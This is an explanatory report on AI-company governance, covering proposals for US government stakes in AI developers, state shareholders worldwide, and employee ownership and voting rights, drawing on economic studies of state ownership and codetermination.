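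The evidence was stronger for changes over time. After the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009 drew attention to global warming, state-owned companies improved their environmental ratings more than other companies did and cut more of their carbon dioxide emissions. The link between state ownership and better ratings came mostly from emerging economies and was stronger among energy companies. It did not appear when the owner was a sovereign fund or a foreign government. Company value did not seem to suffer, which counts against the view that state owners simply waste investors' money.

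Hsu and colleagues think it unlikely that governments bought companies that were already clean, because state ownership changed little during the period and mostly dated from earlier privatizations. It is harder to rule out that governments had kept stakes in the companies that faced the most public pressure to pollute less. The ratings compare each company with others in its industry, which reduces this problem, but a national oil company may still attract more attention than a private rival. The ratings also depend partly on what companies publish about themselves, though this is less of a problem for the emissions data.

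State-owned companies did better at reducing emissions and using fewer resources, but not significantly better at developing cleaner products. A government can often get such reductions by telling managers to meet a target with known methods, whereas a new product depends on managers and researchers coming up with ideas of their own.

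## Governments as shareholders in AI developers

In 2026 American politicians and AI executives proposed that the federal government own part of the country's leading AI developers. The proposals range from a gift of 5% of the shares, which might bring no influence, to a compulsory transfer of half the shares with seats on every board. None had become law or a signed deal by early December. But the federal government already owns a large stake in Intel and a golden share in US Steel, and governments in China, the Gulf and Europe own parts of AI developers.

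### Proposals to share the profits

In April OpenAI published a policy paper that called for a public wealth fund. According to Fortune (2026), AI companies would provide some of the initial money for the nationally managed fund, which would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. The fund would need no control rights to do this. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* calls the fund's mechanisms vague.

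A more specific offer became public in July. Altman had suggested that OpenAI give the US government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). Under the proposal, other leading developers, such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, would give up stakes of the same size. The talks were at an early stage, according to *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026). The reports mention no board seats or special votes.

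Even with ordinary votes, a 5% shareholder would have little influence. At OpenAI, only the Foundation appoints directors. At Anthropic, 5% of the Class A shares would carry about 2.5% of the general vote and no say over the four directors the trust elects. At Meta, Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

President Trump has shown interest in such a deal without saying what rights the government would want. In June he spoke of a "partnership" in which the public would receive pieces of the companies. Officials had discussed voluntary donations of shares, with the returns perhaps going to households as dividends, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026). *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) describes an interview published on October 1 in which Trump ruled out nationalizing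 the developers but answered "I might" when asked about taking shares in them. Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in that company.

Trump probably can't carry out such a plan alone. Congress would have to create a fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and decide how to use the proceeds, according to American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?*. Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but no formal fund exists. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says an executive order can't create one.

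### Half of every class of shares

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have voting rights in AI companies as well as a share of their profits. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales to pay a tax in newly issued stock. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government. An investor who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

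An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the government's shares and use them to put its representatives on each company's board. The president would appoint the commission's seven members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, subject to Senate approval. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for causes such as neglect of duty.

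In a company with many small shareholders, half the votes would be enough for the government to choose the whole board, because some other shareholders wouldn't vote. If 80% of the private shares voted, the government would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or about 56%. The outcome is less clear at OpenAI and Anthropic, because the U.S. Senate's text of the bill gives the government half of each class of stock, which appears to include the special shares held by OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust.

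The trust and the commission would each hold half of the Class T votes. Neither would have a majority, so the trust could no longer replace any of its four directors without the commission's agreement. OpenAI's Foundation would face the same problem with its Class N shares. The bill also bars AI companies from sharing directors with organizations that aren't AI companies, which would probably end the overlap between OpenAI's two boards.

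Under the bill, the government's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't rank these goals. Directors could pursue them even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders couldn't sue over those decisions. The bill also overrides duties in a company's charter. A government director at OpenAI could therefore weigh jobs against safety, even though the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety questions.

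Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but his bill would also tax every later issue of shares, including those paid to employees. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion, already half-owned by the government, sells $20 billion of new shares. It must also give the government the same number of shares, worth another $20 billion, for free. The government and the existing private shareholders would each bear half of that cost. Private shareholders would therefore lose $10 billion for the company to raise $20 billion, a heavy burden in an industry that depends on outside money.

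Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress. If it hasn't passed when that Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to introduce it again.

*First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), the campaign platform of Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, supports Sanders's transfer of shares and also demands that the public appoint or elect a majority of directors at every frontier developer. Such a majority doesn't depend on owning shares, so a government could control a developer without any claim on its profits.

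| Proposal | Size of the holding | Votes and board seats | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Not specified | None needed | Policy paper |
| Reported OpenAI offer | 5% of each leading developer | None reported | No announced deal |
| Trump's interest in donated shares | Not specified | Not specified | No formal plan |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of every class | Half the votes and the seats they can win | Introduced in the Senate |
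| El-Sayed's platform | Supports Sanders's 50% | A majority of every board | Campaign proposal |

### What the government has done with Intel and US Steel

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, of which $5.7 billion came from unused grants under the 2022 Chips Act. Weeks earlier, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over alleged ties to China, according to The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026), but Tan kept his job.

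The US government's shares in Intel came with few control rights. The government received no board seat, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% of Intel cheaply if the company gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. The warrant can't stop Intel from selling that business, but it makes a sale costly for the other shareholders.

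The government has mainly used its position to find customers for Intel. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel as a supplier, according to Patterson and Mallaby in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Mallaby suspects that Altman hopes for similar help, since investors may value OpenAI more highly if they expect the government to send it business. OpenAI says the 5% offer is meant to share the gains from AI with the public, and both motives could be real.

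Intel's managers could still make unpopular decisions after the government bought a stake. By Mallaby's estimate, the company then cut about 15% of its workforce. Politicians who wanted extra jobs, like those in Shleifer and Vishny's model, would have tried to prevent the cuts. But a company may have less reason to compete by making better chips if its largest shareholder recruits customers for it.

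Trump has said the government's investment in Intel made about $60 billion. That is close to the peak value of the whole stake, which later fell to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Taxpayers still had a large gain on paper. It is less clear that government ownership caused the gain, because shares in other chipmakers rose too, and the government could have helped Intel without owning any of it.

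When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government received a golden share as a condition of approving the sale. The share carries no significant claim on profits, but it lets the president veto some plant closures, moves of jobs abroad and other named decisions. The administration used it to stop US Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to R Street, a think tank that favors free markets.

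Managers had less freedom over closures at US Steel, where the government held one special share, than at Intel, where it owned a tenth of the company. A plan to give the government 5% of OpenAI might affect its managers very little, whereas a single share with a veto over model releases could constrain them a great deal.

### State shareholders in China, the Gulf and Europe

Some Chinese state holdings, known in China as special management shares, resemble the golden share in US Steel. In 2021 a company backed by China's internet regulator took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The subsidiary holds licenses for ByteDance's Chinese apps, and ByteDance has said the stake doesn't affect its business outside China.

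ByteDance also develops the Doubao AI models, but there is no well-documented case of the state's director deciding how to train or release one. The regulator may not need the director for that, since companies in China must already register generative AI services with it before offering them to the public.

Other Chinese developers have more ordinary state shareholders. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, has long been the largest shareholder in the speech and language company iFlytek, with about a tenth of the shares. In March 2025, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) in the model developer Zhipu. Zhipu said the Hangzhou money would help it serve businesses in that region. This fits a city government's interest in local growth, though a private investor might also have wanted Zhipu to pursue those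 customers.

Gulf governments own some developers outright. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched the developer Humain in 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chair. In Abu Dhabi, the government's Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon models. It released the weights of one of the largest in May 2023 and soon dropped a royalty on commercial use. State ownership can't be the only reason developers give models away, since Meta also released model weights for free around that time. But a private company that needed revenue might have kept the royalty.

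G42, also in Abu Dhabi, is a clearer case of managers responding to a government, though a foreign one. Mubadala, the emirate's fund, owns part of G42, whose chair is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Under American pressure, G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems and sold its investments in China. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a board seat. The United States owned no shares in G42 but controlled access to the chips G42 wanted.

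Gulf funds also own small stakes in American developers. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It has no publicly known right to choose their directors, and there is little evidence of whether it has influenced their managers.

France has a minority stake in Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, through the state investment bank Bpifrance. The most visible new influence over Mistral went to a private shareholder in 2025, when the Dutch company ASML bought about 11% of Mistral and received a seat on its strategic committee. In 2023, France argued for lighter European rules on models like Mistral's, as did Germany and Italy, which owned no part of Mistral. All three governments may have wanted to support European companies, so France's position is not clear evidence that it was protecting its investment.

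### The case for a public stake

Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the profits. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% annual payment from the fund would give every American more than $1,000. Mallaby argues that if AI raises profits while replacing workers, most of the benefit will go to people who already own shares, and the poorer half of Americans own only about 2.5% of the country's wealth.

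A government could share those gains without running the companies. It could collect a cash tax on their profits or own non-voting shares. A profit tax would raise nothing until a developer earned a profit, which may be years after it becomes enormously valuable. Shares would give the public part of that value early, and the public would lose no cash if the value disappeared.

DeHaven objects that the funds in Norway and Alaska drew on oil revenue that their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take a half share of private companies. Sanders replies that the companies never owned the training material. That is a reasonable argument for some public payment, but it doesn't show that the public should get half, or that its share should include votes.

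Some supporters think even these plans are too small. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, estimate that a 5% stake in six large AI companies would be worth about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of its original shares each year and their price grew by 10% annually, it would raise about $1.4 trillion in ten years but have no shares left. They prefer a permanent fund that spends only its returns.

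Sanders's fund is meant to be permanent, and annual payments of five percent of its $7 trillion would total $350 billion. Under the bill, these payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the cash would have to come from company dividends. A developer losing billions of dollars has no profits to distribute. The commission would then have to pay households less than Sanders promises or press companies for cash they might otherwise spend on research and testing.

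The argument for giving governments votes is stronger if it rests on risk. People who would suffer from a dangerous model have no vote at an AI company, and the law on public benefit corporations gives them no right to sue. Sanders says the commission could block decisions that hurt Americans. The bill's findings also quote Anthropic as proposing a sovereign fund to "shape the sector's behavior" as well as to spread its wealth.

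A public shareholder might not be cautious. If a six-month pause lowered the value of Sanders's fund by 10%, then at a payout of 5%, the annual payments would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 per person. Voters would notice the smaller check immediately, but they might never learn that the pause had prevented an accident. OpenAI's Foundation has a similar conflict between the value of its shares and its duty to be careful, but without the pressure from voters.

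### Owner, customer and regulator

DeHaven's main objection is that the federal government might go easy on AI companies it owned to protect its investment, or favor them over smaller rivals. It already buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. The American Action Forum expects government-backed developers to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. It also fears that customers would choose a model for its maker's ties to the White House instead of its quality. Lutnick's calls on behalf of Intel make that fear more credible.

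A government that owns shares in a company it regulates can reduce the conflict of interest by having different people vote the shares and enforce the law. The commissioners in Sanders's proposal would serve fixed five-year terms, couldn't own shares in AI companies, and would have to publish their votes. These rules would make secret favors harder, but the government would still have an interest in the dividends. The Intel deal, which the administration negotiated itself, has no equivalent rules.

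David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, worries more about political control of what AI models tell people. He warns that a government that owns AI could use it to watch citizens, rewrite history and reward approved behavior. A government could also try to do this by threatening a private company, but the company could refuse in public or go to court. Directors chosen by the government would be less likely to do either.

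R Street argues from history that state shareholding reliably brings stagnation. Its best example is the French carmaker Renault. A French law had recently given long-term shareholders, including the state, double votes unless a company opted out, and Renault's board backed a resolution to keep one vote per share. In 2015 France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15% to nearly 20% so that it could defeat the resolution. The case shows that a small public stake may not stay small, because a government can buy more shares and change the law on how many votes they carry.

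R Street's other examples are weaker. It blames Germany's slow broadband on the state's stake in Deutsche Telekom and contrasts it with faster progress in Scandinavia, even though the Norwegian and Swedish governments also owned large parts of their main telephone companies. Airbus suffered when French and German leaders argued over which country would lose jobs after delays to the A380, but it also became Boeing's equal, and R Street concedes that its record is mixed. As with the studies of state-owned firms, these few examples can't show that state ownership caused the companies' troubles.

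The effect on competition may be the most distinctive problem with owning half of every developer. If OpenAI took $1 billion of profit from Anthropic, the government would gain $500 million on one holding and lose $500 million on the other. The government would therefore have little reason to want either company to cut prices or beat the other to a new product. Sanders's bill bars the commission from voting its shares in a way that coordinates rivals, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the government's directors share the same goals.

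Less competition could improve safety, because a developer is more willing to delay a dangerous model if its rivals delay too. A shareholder that owned half of each company could ask all of them to wait. The ban on coordination might prevent this, since a joint delay affects how the companies compete. Sanders's bill doesn't make an exception for safety, so the commission might have to persuade each company separately.

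### What a government can do without shares

The US government owned no shares in Anthropic when it stopped the company from offering its two most advanced model families, Mythos and Fable, in June 2026. Anthropic disabled access to them to comply with an export control directive, according to Avcioglu. At the end of the month, Anthropic said the government had cleared it to restore access after the company took steps to address officials' safety concerns. Few shareholders could have acted so quickly, and the public record shows no action as drastic by OpenAI's safety committee.

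Earlier that month Trump had signed a much milder order. It asked, but did not require, developers to let the government examine advanced models for 30 days before release (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Such a preview gives officials some of what a director would know. But a director could ask questions months earlier, while the company was still deciding how to train and test the model. Officials who see only the finished model may also be too late to prevent an accident during testing.

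The government can also influence who runs a company. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November, allegedly after intense White House lobbying, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*. The government had no stake in Nvidia. Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?* reports that Huang denied Trump had pressured the board and said the directors decided independently, but acknowledged that the administration had given them assurances. The government does not need shares to collect money from a company either. Under a licensing rule from January 2026, it takes part of the proceeds when Nvidia sells certain AI chips to China.

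AI developers can resist such powers, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had a defense contract worth up to $200 million but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic still refused in February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The label also threatened Anthropic's business with other defense contractors.

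Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public stance. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law. Both rulings were preliminary and applied only while the cases continued. They left Anthropic partly protected and gave the government a reason to be more careful about its legal grounds.

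A 5% stake in Anthropic would have given the government no more formal power in this dispute. With half of the votes and several board seats, government directors could have argued for dropping the two restrictions and, with enough support on the board, changed the company's policy. Anthropic would then have had nothing to sue over. An agency that punishes a company needs legal authority and may have to defend its reasons before a judge, whereas a shareholder can usually vote against a director without giving a reason.

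A cautious government might also want shares for that freedom. With a majority on the board, it could stop a dangerous experiment that no law or contract covered, provided its directors knew enough to recognize the danger.

A golden share could give the state a limited power, such as a veto over releasing a model's weights, without giving it a reason to want higher profits. If the veto were tightly worded, managers could pursue other projects without fear of interference. The US government asked for its golden share in US Steel in the name of national security, but then used it to keep an unprofitable plant open.

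## Employee ownership, employee votes and the threat to leave

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees forced the board to reinstate the chief executive it had just dismissed. Neither they nor the company's investors had the votes to do this, but the "unprecedented employee revolt", as Stokel-Walker calls it, worked because nearly all the employees threatened to resign at once. Anthropic has since given its staff a formal vote on some questions through a special class of shares. Such a vote could make a developer more or less careful, depending on what its employees want, and many of them have become rich from the growth that caution might slow.

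### What staff can own, vote on and threaten

Employees can own valuable shares in a company and still have almost no influence over it. At Anthropic, employees who hold Class A shares vote alongside the public, and the founders' special share outvotes them all. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the prospectus warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

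In other arrangements, employees vote because they work for the company, whether or not they own any of it. In large German companies, for example, they elect up to half of the board that supervises the managers. A director whom employees elect sees confidential papers and votes on everything that reaches the board, including who runs the company. Employees who vote only on specified matters have to wait until one comes up.

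Employees need no legal right to resign together. A mass resignation can defeat any decision that the company needs its staff to carry out, but only if most of them take part and managers can't replace them quickly.

| What employees have | What it lets them do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | Share in the company's value and vote with other investors | Anthropic's Class A shares |
| Votes as staff | Help decide named matters | Anthropic's Class E shares |
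| Elected directors | Take part in all the board's decisions | Large German companies |
| The ability to leave together | Make a decision too costly to carry out | OpenAI in 2023 |

In 2025 Anthropic let employees who had been there for at least two years sell up to a fifth of their shares back to the company, with a limit of $2 million each (The Decoder, *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). In February 2026 it opened a sale in which current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares in total (Transformer, *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. Sales like these turn paper wealth into cash, so employees have less to lose if the company later gives up some growth.

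### The votes attached to Class E

Class E shares are for Anthropic's employees other than its co-founders. They carry no claim on profits and give holders a vote only on what NDTV Profit calls "limited matters." Those matters don't include the ordinary election of directors, in which only the trust, the founders and the Class A holders vote. Employees also can't use Class E shares to vote on the release of a model.

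If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's trust, the limited matters probably include changes to the trust or its powers. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer, Anthropic's charter before the listing had no provision that let other shareholders override the trust, and it allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only with the trust's consent. Loops inferred that any means of dismantling the trust had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

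In September The Information reported that the employee shares would carry tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). When the seven founders disagree, at least on general matters, their share follows the Class A votes, so staff don't break the tie. The charter in force before the listing gave the chief executive the role of settling ties on the board. The most likely remaining tie is between the founders and the trust. If the founders wanted to reduce the trust's powers and the trustees refused, the employees' votes would decide the outcome.

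On that reading, Class E restrains the founders as well as the trustees, because the founders need employees' support to overrule the trust. Employees who value the trust can protect it by voting no. But the executives who want their votes also set their pay and decide on their promotions. A secret ballot would make it easier for employees to vote no.

According to Mowshowitz, these votes at Anthropic are almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. An engineer who pledges 5,000 shares has about ten times the votes of one who pledges 500, and one who pledges nothing has hardly any, however many shares they own. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new 'public benefit'* reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its program for matching pledged shares. If those pledges determine the votes, the other half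 of the staff has little say.

The rule also favors people who joined early. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. A $500,000 grant of shares at the first valuation contained up to 16 times as many shares as the same grant at the second, though the ratio is lower because Anthropic issued shares in between. If both recipients pledged half their shares, the earlier one would have far more votes. The company had a little over 800 employees at the time of the 2025 buyback and about 5,300 by September 2026, so most of the staff joined after the buyback.

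Tying votes to charitable pledges is an unusual way to address the worry that employees with large holdings may oppose anything that lowers the share price. An employee who has pledged half of their shares has given up half of the personal gain, but the remaining half may still be worth millions. Donors can also want a high share price for the sake of the charities they support. An employee who expects a pledge to pay for thousands of malaria nets has an unselfish reason to dislike a costly delay.

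Class E expires when the founders' special share does. If most of the founders left and a new chief executive took over, the staff would lose their votes at the end of the same transition period. Perhaps Anthropic intends this to protect the trust, since founders and employees could no longer overrule it after the transition. It also means staff can't use these votes to restrain whoever eventually replaces the founders.

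### Huawei's employee shareholders

Huawei, the Chinese technology company that develops the Pangu AI models, describes itself as owned by its employees. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds about 1% of the parent company. A trade union committee holds the rest on behalf of more than 140,000 current and retired staff. These employees elect a commission of representatives, with one vote per share, and the commission elects the board.

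On paper this is much more power than Anthropic's staff have. *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019), by Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke, argues that employees hold only "virtual stock," a contractual right to part of the profits, and don't own the company. They can't sell this stock to outsiders, and most must give it up when they leave. The legal owner is the union committee, and trade unions in China answer to higher union bodies, which the Communist Party controls, rather than to their members. The paper concludes that if Huawei's committee works like other Chinese unions, the state may in effect control the company.

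Huawei replied that the committee is only a legal vehicle for holding the shares and leaves business decisions to the board that the representatives elect. That may well be true. Chinese company law made it hard for thousands of people to hold shares directly, so even a company that really wanted to share its profits widely would have needed some vehicle. Balding and Clarke show that the employees' legal rights are weak, but not that officials run Huawei through its union.

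Neither account shows that employees control the company. Ren has a veto over some major decisions, and there is no well-known case in which the representatives rejected the leadership's plans or voted out a board it supported. An employee who led a campaign against the leadership would risk losing their job and the right to a valuable share of the profits. The elections may therefore mainly confirm choices that senior managers have already made.

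Huawei's employees buy virtual shares at a price based on the company's book value and sell them back on the same basis. Research spending lowers profits now and may not raise book value for years, so staff who expected to leave soon would have reason to vote against it. Yet Huawei spent about a fifth of its revenue on research and development in 2024. Its employees may be unusually patient, or they may not decide how much the company invests.

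### Can employees run a company?

In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that employees own so few large companies mainly because they would disagree about how to run them. Nearly all investors want the company to be worth more, but employees may want quite different things from one another. Settling their disputes takes time and can produce bad decisions.

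Law firms are Hansmann's best example of employee control that works. The partners do similar work, and many firms have paid partners of the same age about the same amount. Employee ownership was more troubled at United Airlines, where employees took lower pay in 1994 in return for 55% of the company. Pilots, mechanics and office staff had different interests, and the flight attendants refused to take part. A cut in flights might put pilots out of work and leave the office staff unaffected. United filed for bankruptcy in 2002, but it is hard to blame employee ownership because air travel had collapsed after the attacks of September 2001.

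AI developers look more like United Airlines than like a law firm, because their employees have varied interests. A safety researcher may want six more months of testing on a model that a salesperson has already promised to customers. A programmer whose shares are worth $20 million has different concerns from one who joined last month. Anthropic's rule for Class E reduces this variety among voters by giving most of the votes to people who have chosen to give money away. This may make the staff easier to unite, but the voters may not represent the other employees.

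Michael Jensen and William Meckling raised another objection in *Rights and Production Functions* (1979). They argued that workers in control would invest too little, because they share in a company's income only while they work there. For example, a worker-controlled factory might consider a machine that costs $12 million and brings in $3 million a year for six years. It is a good investment, returning $18 million in total before interest. But workers who expect to leave after three years would receive only $9 million of that, so they would vote to pay themselves the $12 million instead.

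This problem largely disappears if employees own shares they can sell. A buyer will pay for the machine's later income, so an employee who leaves after three years can receive the value of that income by selling shares. Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to sell shares at prices that depend heavily on profits many years away, so they are more likely to favor too much investment in future growth than too little.

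Jensen and Meckling also considered codetermination, in which the law gives workers seats on company boards. They asked why owners so rarely adopted it voluntarily if it made companies more productive. Richard Freeman and Edward Lazear answered in *An Economic Theory of Works Councils* (1995) that giving workers more power may increase the total gain from running the company and still leave the owners worse off. If a company produces gains of 100 and the workers get 20%, the owners keep 80. A works council that raised the total to 120 but increased the workers' share to 40% would leave the owners with 72, so they would reject it.

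Freeman and Lazear argue that the gain from giving workers a say comes largely from better information. Managers may exaggerate a company's troubles to hold down wages, so workers don't believe them even when the troubles are real. Workers may hide a faster way of doing a job if they fear that managers will use it to cut staff. Each side has more reason to tell the truth if workers can check the accounts and influence what the company does next.

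A frontier developer's board also needs information from staff, because the people who train and test a model may notice a problem weeks before executives mention it. A director elected by staff might have heard informally about the unusual activity that preceded OpenAI's July 2026 incident. But the employees who noticed the activity hadn't understood it, so the director might have learned only that something looked odd.

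Employee directors could also weaken managers' initiative, since employees have a motive to block projects that threaten their jobs. A manager who expects a fight over automating a department may not prepare a plan for it. But employees who had a say in a plan may be more willing to make it work, which would give the manager a reason to propose more.

### What German and Nordic boards show

Germany has the longest experience with employee directors. In most companies with more than 500 employees, workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In most with more than 2,000, they elect half. Shareholders can normally still outvote them, because the chair, whom shareholders can choose alone if necessary, casts a second vote in a tie. On a board of 12, if all six worker directors oppose a factory closure and all six shareholder directors support it, the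 closure passes by seven votes to six.

Comparing companies that have employee directors with companies that don't is a poor way to measure the directors' effect, because the law applies to bigger companies, which differ in many other respects. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found in a 2004 study that German companies where workers held half the board seats traded at a 31% discount to those where workers held a third. But the first group consists of companies with over 2,000 employees, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they could measure.

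Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) made a better comparison in *Labor in the Boardroom*, using German stock corporations founded shortly before and shortly after a reform in August 1994. Until then, stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of the supervisory board, even if they were small. The reform abolished this rule for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones, so two similar companies founded a few months apart could have different boards for decades. To account for other differences between older and younger companies, the researchers made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

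The companies with worker directors invested more. They had more capital, such as buildings and machines, both in total and per worker, and they outsourced less of their production. The board seats did not raise wages and had no clear effect on profits. These results are close to the opposite of what Jensen and Meckling predicted, and of the related fear that owners will stop investing if workers have the power to claim the returns.

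The design is persuasive because the reform was abrupt, which gave founders little time to delay incorporation to avoid worker directors. The cause of the extra investment is less clear. Workers may have pressed for new machines in their own plants instead of contracts for outside suppliers, or regular contact with the board may have made both sides more willing to commit to long projects. Machines are also an imperfect measure of managerial initiative, because a company can buy a lot of equipment without its managers having any new ideas.

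Studies from other Nordic and German settings mostly find small effects. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) examined a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees the right to representatives on boards or advisory bodies. Covered companies became a little more productive and more likely to survive than slightly smaller ones. Workers were no less likely to quit, and their jobs improved slightly at most.

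*Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) found that people in Norway earn more at companies with employee directors, but only because those companies tend to be large and unionized. Among companies of similar size and union membership, employee directors made little or no difference to pay.

Kim, Maug and Schneider found a larger effect in Germany in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (2018). In industry downturns, skilled workers were better protected against layoffs at companies where staff elected half the board, but unskilled workers were not. The skilled workers accepted wages about 3.3% lower in return. Employee directors evidently looked after some employees better than others, much as Hansmann would expect.

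Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed this research in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and concluded that the effects of board representation are close to zero or slightly positive. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little real power. Giving employees a minority of seats doesn't seem to harm investment or productivity, but we can't infer from this evidence what happens when employees can outvote everyone else.

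### When employees hold shares with votes

Employee share ownership has been studied even more often, usually with modest results. *Employee Ownership and Firm Performance* (O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2016) combined 102 samples covering about 57,000 firms and found a correlation of 0.04 between the two, which accounts for less than 1% of the differences in performance between firms. Some of that may arise because successful firms are more willing to give employees shares.

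The effects of employee ownership seem to depend on how many shares employees own and why the company issued them. E. Han Kim and Paige Ouimet (2014) studied American companies that set up share plans for their whole workforce. Plans with less than 5% of the shares tended to benefit both workers and other shareholders, particularly at companies of moderate size. Larger plans had weaker effects on average, and companies often created them for reasons such as saving cash or giving managers a friendly block of votes against a takeover.

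*When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (Faleye, Mehrotra and Morck, 2006) found that listed American companies whose employees controlled at least 5% of the votes invested less in long-term assets, took fewer risks and grew more slowly than others. The paper argued that employees use their votes to protect their wages and jobs as well as the value of their shares. But if managers had given employees these shares to fend off a takeover, the companies might have grown slowly because managers no longer feared losing their jobs, not because employees had votes.

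That study's finding that employees with votes take fewer risks is weak evidence that staff votes would slow AI developers down. It probably doesn't carry over because frontier AI researchers may depend mainly on shares, rather than on wages as a typical worker at an ordinary company does.

A product launch might have an 80% chance of raising the share price by 30% and a 20% chance of destroying the company. A factory worker has $20,000 in shares and would lose $50,000 in wages while looking for another job. Weighted by probability, the worker's possible gain is $4,800 and the possible loss is $14,000, so the worker votes no. A researcher with $10 million in shares, who would lose $250,000 in pay before finding another job, has a weighted gain of $2.4 million and a weighted loss of about $2.05 million, and so has a financial reason to vote yes.

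Neither of them has counted harm to the public. The calculation could also change if the researcher sells most of the shares or doesn't want to risk all of the $10 million held in one company. So large shareholdings don't always lead staff to favor growth, but they remove the reason for caution that Faleye and colleagues thought they had found in ordinary companies. The main reason left is the employees' own concern about the risks.

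### Did money decide the OpenAI letter?

OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to sign their 2023 letter, since Altman's return would rescue a lucrative sale of their shares. They complained in the letter that the board had told the company's leaders that destroying OpenAI "would be consistent with the mission." The board's position is defensible, since a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity might have to close a dangerous company. But employees would have lost their jobs, their projects and perhaps several million dollars each.

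It is still hard to tell how much the money mattered to the employees who signed, because they had other possible reasons. The board hadn't explained its accusation, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and anyone who hesitated could see colleagues' names accumulating on the list. Researchers also can't easily test whether employees with more shares were more likely to sign, because almost nobody declined.

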